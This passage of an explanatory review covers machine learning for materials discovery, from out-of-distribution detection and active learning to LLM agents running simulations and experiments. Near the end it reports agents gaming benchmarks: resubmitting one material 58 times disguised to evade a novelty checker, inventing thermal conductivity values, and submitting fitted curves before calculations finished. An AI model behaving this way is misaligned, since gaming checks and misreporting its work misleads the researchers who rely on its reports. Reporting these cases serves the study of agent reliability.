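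The 15 detectors included methods that measure distances to neighbours, estimate density or try to isolate unusual points. Yu and colleagues used AUC to score how reliably each detector rated crystals from the smaller group as more unusual than those from the larger. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The detectors' average scores ranged from 0.496 to 0.531, whereas scores above 0.85 are common on images.

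To find out why, the team trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the same representations with the correct group labels. Nobody could use such a probe in a real search, because training it requires examples of the unfamiliar group, but it shows whether the representations contain the information needed to tell the groups apart.

| Property | Average detector, AUC | Probe, AUC | ALIGNN's error, larger group | ALIGNN's error, smaller group |
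|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.522 | 0.599 | 0.447 | 0.480 |
| Shear modulus (log) | 0.524 | 0.600 | 0.074 | 0.098 |
| Bulk modulus (log) | 0.504 | 0.494 | 0.060 | 0.061 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.034 | 0.033 |
| Phonon frequency | 0.502 | 0.499 | 34.9 | 38.3 |

For refractive index and shear modulus, the probe detected differences that the detectors missed, in some combinations almost perfectly. Yu and colleagues call this a method bottleneck, which a better detector could remove. For the other three properties, even the probe did no better than chance. Yu and colleagues call this an encoder bottleneck, meaning that the network had discarded the information while learning the property. Bulk modulus, for example, depends mostly on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it without retaining information about which elements are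 present. The method bottleneck is the less secure of the two findings, because the probe's advantage falls below the team's own cutoff when it is measured against the best detector instead of the average one.

The error columns suggest a simpler explanation for the encoder bottleneck. Errors on bulk modulus and perovskites hardly differed between the groups, and in 111 of the 264 combinations the smaller group's error was no higher than the larger group's. Li and colleagues would call many of these groups statistically but not representationally out-of-distribution, so a detector would be correct not to flag them.

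The splits may also be faulty. For perovskites, ALIGNN and CGCNN each have the same error to four decimal places whether the split is by oxygen or by nitrogen, although the two rules should divide the crystals differently. If a mistake had made the splits for these three properties effectively random, the probes, detectors and errors would look much as they do. This can't be determined from the published numbers, but others should be able to check it with the released code and splits. The results for refractive index and shear modulus would stand either way, and the best detector averaged only 0.57 and 0.56 on those properties.

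The detectors were of some use for finding bad predictions, even where they could not separate the groups. Yu and colleagues tested eight of them by rejecting the cases each one scored as most unusual. This removed large errors more effectively than rejecting cases at random. Depending on the detector, it closed 14% to 37% of the gap between random rejection and a perfect ordering by error.

### Error bars under shift

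MOOD left out ensembles and other methods in which the model estimates its own uncertainty. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods in *Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification*, using MatUQ, a benchmark of 1,375 tasks from six datasets. Most tasks hold out clusters of similar structures or cases from sparse regions of the data. For one type of split, the team chose the number of clusters that produced the largest errors, so those tasks are deliberately hard.

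All twelve graph networks in the test used both methods. In Monte Carlo dropout, the network makes the same prediction 50 times with different units switched off at random, and the variance of the answers measures uncertainty. In evidential regression, the network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution over the answer. Tan and colleagues also combined the two. The best of the three measures for each dataset had these rank correlations with the actual errors:

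| Property | Best rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.61 |
| Energy to peel off a single layer | 0.40 |
| Band gap | 0.32 |
| Shear modulus | 0.25 |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.22 |
| Superconducting transition temperature | 0.15 |

A correlation of 0.61 is good enough to decide which predictions to check first, but one of 0.15 is little help. Dropout alone had a correlation of 0.02 on shear modulus. Picking the best measure for each dataset required knowing the true answers.

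The uncertainties were also unreliable as absolute numbers. On the hardest refractive-index tasks, the twelve networks had similar mean errors, from 1.51 to 1.67, but their average evidential uncertainty ranged from 0.9 to 330,000. Tan and colleagues report that training with these methods cut prediction errors by 70.6% on three datasets. They took most of the comparison figures from an earlier publication instead of retraining the comparison networks, so other differences in training could account for part of the gain.

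### Applicability domains that worked

Schultz and colleagues had much better results with the density measure d. They mostly defined a prediction as in-domain if its error was smaller than the average error from always guessing the mean. They trained four types of model on five datasets, held out whole clusters of data as well as random samples, and looked for the value of d that best separated in-domain from out-of-domain predictions.

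For a random forest on an artificial dataset, 93% of the predictions that passed the check were in-domain, and the check passed 86% of all in-domain predictions. The F1 score was above 0.7 in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. This overstates how well the method works, because in seven combinations the chosen threshold accepted essentially every prediction, which gives a high F1 whenever most predictions are in-domain. The random forest for superconductors, for example, scored 0.77 without filtering anything out. Still, d ranked predictions better than chance in all 20 cases, so a stricter threshold could have made use of that ranking.

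When the team averaged errors over groups of cases with similar d, the separation was perfect in 16 of the 20 combinations. Averaging evens out chance variation in individual errors. However, the team chose each threshold using the same groups it then scored, which it acknowledges can overfit.

Jacobs and colleagues applied the method to their 33 random forests. It classified cases correctly more than 80% of the time for 30 of the properties. As with the top-10% tasks, this accuracy means little without knowing how many cases were in-domain. They then screened 19 million possible perovskite oxides for use as catalysts. The models predicted that 1.35 million would be stable enough, but 517,000 of these were outside the stability model's domain. The thermal expansion model had only 137 training examples, and only 177 of the 12,530 materials that reached that stage were within its domain. Nobody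 made the rejected materials or calculated their properties, so the screen shows how many materials a domain check can exclude but not how often it was right to exclude them.

### Why the verdicts differ

In MOOD, a detector had to recognise a group defined by a chemical or structural rule, regardless of how well the model performed on that group. In their work on applicability domains, Schultz and colleagues instead mostly asked whether the model performed badly.

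They also set a lenient standard, requiring only that a prediction beat guessing the mean. When they cut the permitted error on the artificial dataset to a quarter of that limit, the check became stricter and still worked, with 97% of accepted predictions in-domain. When they cut it to a hundredth of the original limit, only 19% of accepted predictions were in-domain. Density can separate useful predictions from useless ones but cannot pick out the very accurate ones, so a stability prediction that passes such a check may still be wrong.

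The representations also differed. The random forests mostly used 25 designed inputs, which preserve chemical differences whether or not they affect the property. A graph network's learned representation may lose those differences. Jacobs and colleagues avoided graph networks because nobody had validated the method on them. MOOD included a broadly similar density estimate, which averaged 0.518.

Detection also depends on how far the test cases lie from the training data. A density check on a model of steel strength flagged nearly all copper and aluminium alloys as unfamiliar. The check did worse on a dataset about how atoms diffuse through metals, where the unfamiliar groups overlapped with the familiar one. Ensuring that 95% of accepted cases were chemically similar to the training data meant rejecting 80% of the similar ones.

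### Choosing what to measure next

A warning is more valuable if someone can act on it by collecting the missing data. Active learning turns this into a loop:

1. Train a model on the data so far.
2. Predict the property and its uncertainty for every candidate.
3. Measure the candidates that look most informative or most promising.
4. Add the results to the training data and repeat.

*Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Materials Science* (Morgan and Jacobs, 2020) describes the choice in step 3 as a balance between exploiting what the model has learned and exploring where its predictions are uncertain. One common rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to each prediction and selects the candidate with the highest total. If the predictions are 5.0 ± 0.1 for candidate A and 4.6 ± 0.5 for candidate B, adding twice the uncertainty gives 5.2 and 5.6, so the laboratory measures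 B.

The loop repairs coverage when the list of candidates includes the missing region, the laboratory can measure cases there, and the uncertainty is higher there. A few examples can then help a great deal, as they did for hydrogen compounds and for the new alloys, where disagreement between models was one way of choosing them. The five trees in the earlier example would fail the last condition because their spread is the same at x = 1 and x = 3, so the loop would not prioritise cases further out. The loop also cannot help when the input omits the cause, and it may waste measurements on cases that are uncertain only because they are noisy.

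Morgan and Jacobs list several early successes. In one, researchers started with five materials and found polymers with high glass transition temperatures. In another, a machine-led search for conditions that crystallise a compound covered about six times as much of the space of conditions as people did, and its model predicted crystallisation about 5% more accurately. However, the Haverford experiments showed that people are a weak baseline for this kind of work.

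A fairer comparison is between active learning and random selection or an evenly spread design. With a fixed kernel, a Gaussian process's variance does not depend on the labels, so a loop that always measures the point of highest variance could plan every measurement in advance. Such a loop is a way of spreading points out, which can be an advantage in itself. Nine random points between 0 and 1 leave a largest gap of 0.29 on average, while nine evenly spaced points leave gaps of 0.10. But spacing points evenly does not require a model. Active learning is more useful when there are too many input variables for an even grid, or when the results show that some regions need closer study than others.

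Hossain and colleagues made a controlled comparison of this kind in their electron-density experiments. When they kept few points, choosing for coverage worked better than selecting at random or keeping only the hardest examples. They already had every label, so they tested the choice of points and not the full active-learning loop. Their result still suggests that selecting only difficult cases can do harm.

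Active learning also complicates testing. The cases it selects are not a random sample of the candidates, so the model's error on them does not estimate its error on the rest, and a conformal interval calibrated on them loses its coverage guarantee. A laboratory that wants a valid error estimate or interval has to measure some candidates drawn at random.

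## Deciding whether to use machine learning for a scientific problem

Scientists can often tell whether machine learning suits a problem before training a model. Six conditions count against using it. Each has a quick practical test and an exception, because machine learning is only one tool among several, as Fujinuma, DeCost and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reflections on the future of machine learning for materials research*.

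### The inputs do not determine the answer

To check whether the inputs determine the result, researchers can search the data for pairs of cases with nearly the same inputs but labels that differ by more than the measurement error. Many such pairs mean that the problem has several answers or that the input omits something important. If the dataset is too small to contain such pairs, a specialist can try to predict a few results from exactly the columns the model will receive. Anything else the specialist asks for, such as the humidity that day, is probably a missing input. Fujinuma and colleagues give the example of dense carbon nanotubes, whose reproducible growth depends on moisture. If nobody records the moisture, researchers can expect a weakly predictive model at best.

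The exception is a problem where any of the possible answers will do, as in much design work, or where the user needs only their average. Carbone also sees no harm in trying machine learning on an inverse problem when nobody knows whether the data contain enough information, as long as people don't confuse a possibility with a certainty.

### The noise is as large as the differences sought

Repeating a few measurements before training will reveal this problem. Suppose the repeats have a standard deviation of σ, and a chemist wants to tell apart two candidates that differ by d. For the difference to be twice its standard error, the chemist needs about 8σ²/d² measurements of each candidate, which is 8 if d equals σ and 128 if d is a quarter of σ.

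Some disagreement between laboratories comes from definitions rather than instruments. Laboratories classify thin metal films as glassy or nanocrystalline by the width of a diffraction peak, but Fujinuma and colleagues report that the cutoff varies between groups from 0.4 to 0.7 inverse ångströms. A film with a peak width of 0.5 inverse ångströms could therefore get either label, and data collections almost never record which cutoff a group used.

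Carbone wrote that no data-driven technique is useful if the targets can't be distinguished from one another. That is true of individual candidates but too strong for trends, because random errors average out. With 400 measurements from each of two families of compounds, the difference between the family averages has a standard error of 0.07σ. A difference of 0.2σ would therefore be clear, although the data would not help a chemist choose between two compounds that differ by that amount.

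### The data were selected by outcome

Researchers can check whether a dataset under-represents failures by comparing its share of failures with the share in a laboratory notebook or a small set of randomly chosen experiments. Fujinuma and colleagues cite the Landolt–Börnstein collection, a reference work in which 71% of the listed alloys can form a metallic glass. The estimated share among all alloys is about 5%.

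A model trained on that collection will greatly overestimate the probability that an alloy forms a glass. If selection into the collection depended only on whether an alloy formed a glass, we can correct the model's odds by multiplying them by (0.05/0.95) / (0.71/0.29), or about 1/47. A predicted probability of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, then becomes odds of about 0.19 to 1, or a probability of about 16%.

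The correction reduces every alloy's odds by the same factor, so it leaves their ranking unchanged. A laboratory that tests alloys from the top of the list down can therefore still use the model. This exception does not apply if the data contain no failures, or if habit also influenced which ingredients people tried. Random experiments, like those at Haverford College, can fix some of these problems. Fujinuma and colleagues point out that chemists still limited even those experiments by deciding to use only amines.

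### A simpler method already answers the question

Keith, Vassilev-Galindo and colleagues (2021) polled scientists anonymously for their review *Combining Machine Learning and Computational Chemistry for Predictive Insights Into Chemical Systems*. One concern was that it can be hard to know whether to use machine learning. The review gives the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, as an example of a good model. Without any training data, the law predicts that a gas heated from 300 K to 330 K at constant pressure will expand by 10%. It becomes inaccurate when a gas doesn't behave ideally, for example at high pressure. More accurate equations have more parameters and give less insight, so machine learning becomes more attractive as the behaviour gets more complicated and measurements accumulate.

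A scientist can test for this condition by scoring the simplest available method and the proposed model on the same held-out cases, then comparing the computing time each requires. Suppose a DFT calculation takes 30 processor-core hours and a new model needs 1,000 calculations for training. The training calculations would take 30,000 core hours, while calculating 300 candidates directly would take only 9,000, so the model would waste computing time. With 100,000 candidates, direct calculation would take 3 million core hours, and the model could save nearly all of that.

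The main exception is when someone else has already trained a model. A universal interatomic potential can be worth using even for a few hundred candidates, provided it works on their kind of chemistry.

### An error is costly and nothing independent will catch it

A scientist deciding whether to use machine learning can imagine one wrong prediction and estimate when someone would first notice it and how much loss it would have caused by then. If acting on a correct prediction gains G and acting on a wrong one loses L, acting on predictions produces a net gain on average only when the error rate is below G/(G + L). If the loss is 99 times the gain, the error rate must be below 1%.

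Independently checking a model's predictions before an error causes a loss removes most of the danger, but the check must be able to detect the model's errors. A density functional theory (DFT) calculation can catch the random errors of a model trained on DFT data, but not errors in DFT itself.

### No labelled deployment data exist for a check

This condition is the easiest to check, because the scientist only has to count the labelled cases that resemble the intended use. With few such cases, the scientist can't show that the model's error rate is low. If a model makes no serious errors on n representative cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its serious error rate is about 3/n. Thirty cases without a serious error are therefore compatible with a rate of 10%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300.

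Carbone turned this condition into a rule: "if the model's performance cannot be verified, it cannot be used." The theory of distribution shift supports him, since the bound on a model's error on new cases includes a term that cannot be measured without labels for those cases. The rule also forces people to ask about deployment data early, when they can still collect some.

However, the rule does not distinguish between publishing a predicted property as a fact and using the prediction to choose what to measure next. Carbone himself recommends active learning, in which measurements check the model while people are using it. Under a narrower rule that fits both uses, nobody should rely on a prediction until someone has tested the model on similar cases or checked that particular prediction. This leaves an exception for models whose useful predictions will all be checked individually.

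### When a poor model is worth having

Such a model can save a great deal of work even if it is usually wrong. Suppose that 1 candidate in 1,000 is good. A model finds 90% of the good candidates and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. For every 1,000 candidates, it passes 0.9 good ones and about 50 bad ones on average, so a laboratory has to check about 56 to get one success. In general, if a share π of the candidates is good, and the model passes a share s of the good ones and f of the bad ones, the number of checks per success is

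1 + (1 − π)f / (πs).

Now suppose the chemistry is unfamiliar, and the model finds only 30% of the good candidates and passes 10% of the bad ones.

| Method | Checks per success | Good candidates lost | Cost per success at $500 a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1,000 | None, if all are checked | $500,000 |
| Model on familiar chemistry | About 56 | 10% | $28,000 |
| Model on unfamiliar chemistry | About 334 | 70% | $167,000 |

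The weakened model still reduces the work by two-thirds. It is worth using if the laboratory needs only one or two good materials, the list of candidates is long, and each check is cheap. It is a poor choice if missing a good candidate matters. If a list contains only three good materials, the weakened model will miss all of them about a third of the time, compared with one time in a thousand for the model on familiar chemistry. It is also useless for showing that a family of compounds contains nothing of interest.

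Checking the shortlist reveals only part of this decline. On familiar chemistry, the chance of 200 checks finding no success is about 3%, so that result would be a strong warning. But these checks can't show how many good candidates the model rejected, and random checks of the rejects would hardly ever find one. A better test is to give the model 20 known good materials of the unfamiliar kind and count how many it passes. It should pass about 18 if it still works and about 6 if it doesn't.

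The calculation also assumes that the checks are perfect. If a check wrongly approves 1% of bad candidates and misses no good ones, about a third of the apparent successes are false on familiar chemistry and about three-quarters on unfamiliar chemistry.

### Alternatives to a purely data-driven model

Direct simulation is suitable when there are few compounds to test and the simulation is known to predict the property well. Its accuracy does not depend on whether anyone has studied a similar compound, but it does depend on the simulation's approximations.

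Designed experiments are often better than machine learning when a process has only a few adjustable settings. Suppose a chemist wants to know how five settings affect a yield. A standard design uses 16 runs, with each setting high in half of them and low in the other half. Every run contributes to the estimate of every effect, and each estimate has a standard error of half the standard deviation of a single run. Changing one setting at a time, with three runs for each change and three for the starting point, takes 18 runs and gives a standard error of 0.82 standard deviations. The designed runs also make better training data for a later model, since the chemist chooses them before seeing any results.

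Hybrid models combine a physical calculation with a learned correction. They have an advantage away from the training data if the correction is a Gaussian process that fades to zero there, because the prediction then returns to the physical calculation rather than to a constant. In *Materials AI Is Advancing Fast, but One Big Piece Is Still Missing*, Osama (2026) reports on a review of 58 new materials foundation models, which can be adapted to many tasks. The review found that 52 used only one type of data, and none of the six that combined several types also had explicit physics built in.

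Sometimes the best investment is better data. Lee (2026) reports in *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors* that Singapore is building a $10 million laboratory, the Materials Data Foundry. Existing records can need extensive correction. When Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *Crucible*, a set of chemistry tasks for AI systems, they found that one large reaction database lists palladium, a common catalyst, as a solvent in thousands of reactions. They also excluded 52,940 reactions because the reported conditions conflicted.

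Whether a simple or a complex method is better for choosing the next experiment depends on the case. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu tested openly available language models on finding molecules with desired properties and on choosing which genes to alter. Gaussian processes and an even simpler method based on a linear model consistently outperformed the language models. When the team randomly shuffled the experimental results, the language models did just as well, so they had not been using the results.

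Andrew Cooper's group at the University of Liverpool reported the opposite result in *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* The group used Bayesian optimisation, a form of active learning, on a ten-variable problem about making hydrogen with light. Adding a language model improved the results, especially early on, when there were few measurements and the model could suggest where to start. According to the university's page on the study, language models alone sometimes did best. These were newer models built for reasoning, which may partly explain the difference from Gupta and colleagues' results. Cooper also co-authored a preprint with a more cautious title, *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment*.

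### Agents that run simulations

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly runs a program or orders an experiment, reads the result and chooses the next step. This weakens some of the six conditions. An agent asked about an unfamiliar compound can run a DFT calculation instead of relying on patterns in its training data, and it can collect labelled cases where none exist. Agents also make simulations easier to run, which strengthens the case for using simulation directly. But the agent still has to set up the calculation properly, and a mistake in the setup can produce a wrong number that looks plausible.

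Agents now do routine calculations well. *AutoDFT* (2026) reports that a system using GPT-5.2 completed 94.1% of 34 DFT tasks. In *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?* (2026), an agent reproduced much harder published calculations with an average error of 0.023 eV. It completed 42% of them on the first attempt and 75% within seven attempts. The study treats these results as an upper limit on performance because the agent had complete information about each calculation.

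*DFT-Agent Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, on more than 200 tasks. Both scored about 0.9 or higher out of 1 on finding a crystal's lowest-energy shape. The hardest task was calculating the elastic tensor, which describes how a crystal resists being stretched and sheared. With only basic tools, Claude scored 0.62 and DeepSeek scored 0.18 because it calculated the right magnitudes but reversed the signs. A set of specialised tools and checks raised DeepSeek's score to 0.40 but did not help Claude.

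The team also audited whether each agent had run the calculations it needed. The audit rejected 26 of 1,648 runs, and 20 of those had answers that looked correct. For instance, an agent could submit an acceptable curve through seven points when only three of the calculations had finished. Several rejections were undeserved because the agents had correct answers but named the wrong log file. The benchmark's reference answer for cobalt oxide was also wrong, because it contained a distortion that is an artifact of the standard DFT approximation. An agent that sensibly refused to submit that answer scored zero.

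*Crucible* covers a wider range of work, with 1,078 tasks that include designing molecules, planning syntheses and interpreting measurements. The best of 14 models, all with openly available weights, scored 0.545. Agents often submitted chemically invalid results after their software had run without errors. For example, a calculation for the wrong arrangement of electron spins can finish normally and return a believable energy. The model that ranked twelfth overall was the best at choosing experiments, so an agent's overall score is a poor guide to how well it will choose them.

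### Over 500 materials and one plausible recipe

Vals AI's *Two Room-Temperature Antiferromagnetic Semiconductor Candidates* (2026) describes how a team of Claude Opus 5.5 agents used density functional theory (DFT) to find two possible materials for computer memory. Chemists first made one in 1999, but Vals AI found no record of anyone making the other, YBaMnFeO₅. The company published its calculations, code and a list of caveats.

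Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* is the largest test so far of whether such materials can be made. Agents in the benchmark must find new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, which would help to cool stacked chips. Seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, proposed more than 500 previously unknown materials that passed the computed criteria. The agents also had to write a recipe for each material. A language model graded the recipes using criteria from human experts, who had reviewed its grading. Only one recipe, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, was plausible. Critical flaws appeared in 81% of GPT-5.6 Sol's recipes, 96% of Claude Opus 5's and 100% of Kimi K3's.

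One reason may be that the criteria require a material to be dynamically stable, meaning its atoms return to their places after a small push. A dynamically stable crystal can still have a high energy above the hull, and may then be very hard to make. Published recipes are also a poor basis for learning which conditions fail. Discovered Materials is trying to make the one material with a plausible recipe, so even that success is a prediction for now.

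Some agents also cheated. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating units, which the novelty checker did not recognise as duplicates. In another, it made up the thermal conductivity in 15 submissions in a row, despite instructions to give only measured values. The grading program recalculates thermal properties, so invented values would not get past it, but a laboratory that relied on the agent's own report would not have had that check.

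### Agents that order experiments

Experiments are a stronger check than simulations, but they are slower. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the A-Lab that handles air-sensitive materials. Agents based on GPT-5 proposed compositions for solid battery electrolytes, and robots made the powders. The laboratory's two furnaces held six samples each, and a heating cycle took 21 hours on average, so it could heat at most about 14 samples a day. At that rate, the 56 checks in the screening example would take about four days, and the 334 checks about 24 days.

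The share of samples that were both pure and good conductors rose from 1.33% (one sample) in the agents' first 75 proposals to 5.33% (four samples) in their last 75. Fei and colleagues describe this as a fourfold increase, but a split at least this uneven would occur about 37% of the time even if the success rate had not changed. The campaign is better evidence that agents can run a long and varied series of experiments, since it covered 72% of the possible pairs of 19 metals. For most proposals, the system set the temperature using a version of Tammann's rule, rather than leaving the choice to the agents.

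Agents can also avoid the bias that comes from trying only what people expect to work. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had an agent test conditions it predicted would fail. In 18 experiments on thin films of a battery material, the agent found that the best crystals grew only between 650 and 690 °C.

Researchers can also supply a missing input. Haozhe Wang's group at Duke University found that published recipes for thin semiconductors often depend on a particular laboratory's equipment, so it gave a language model the details of its own equipment along with the literature. Sun Tao (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* ("A materials scientist dares to hand his laboratory to AI"), reports that the conditions the model suggested worked the first time, where students had expected months of trials. One success does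 not show how often the method works, and Wang says that people remain very important to the process.

It is less clear whether agents learn properly from their results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 25,000 agent runs. Agents obtained a result and then ignored it in 68% of the records, and changed their view after contrary evidence in only 26%. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, which are older than those in most of the other tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also classified the records. Newer models may use evidence better, and shuffling the results, as Gupta and colleagues did, would be a simple way to test this.

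### Whether AI has produced a breakthrough in materials

Konstantin Novoselov, who shared the 2010 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on graphene, said in 2026 that AI had been very active in materials discovery for five or six years but he had not seen any major breakthrough. Zhan Yuan (2026) reports the remark in *AI“找”新材料，会取代科学家吗* ("Will AI that 'finds' new materials replace scientists?"), an article in the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily. In the same article, Zhang Zengzhi of the Chinese Materials Research Society, by contrast, expects AI to transform how people develop materials. He also says a new material usually takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory to practical use. By that measure, five or six years is too short to expect finished products, although it is long enough for a striking laboratory result.

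Supporters expect faster progress once agents connect the separate steps. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a possible system in which agents read the literature and propose catalysts, interatomic potentials screen them, and robots test the best ones. The results then improve the next round of predictions, while people question the assumptions and steer the work. Zheng Xinwei reports in *AI能解题不等于推动数学前进* ("AI solving problems is not the same as advancing mathematics", 2026) that Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, also expects laboratories to become automated. He thinks the difficulty is now choosing among possibilities rather than generating them, and that science keeps poor records of the failures that come before a discovery.

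Chemists already have more than 100,000 metal–organic frameworks, the structures Yaghi helped to develop. In Zhan's article about them, Jürgen Caro of the University of Hannover says the important task is to make the existing ones stable and reusable in the presence of water and impurities, not to develop another 100,000.
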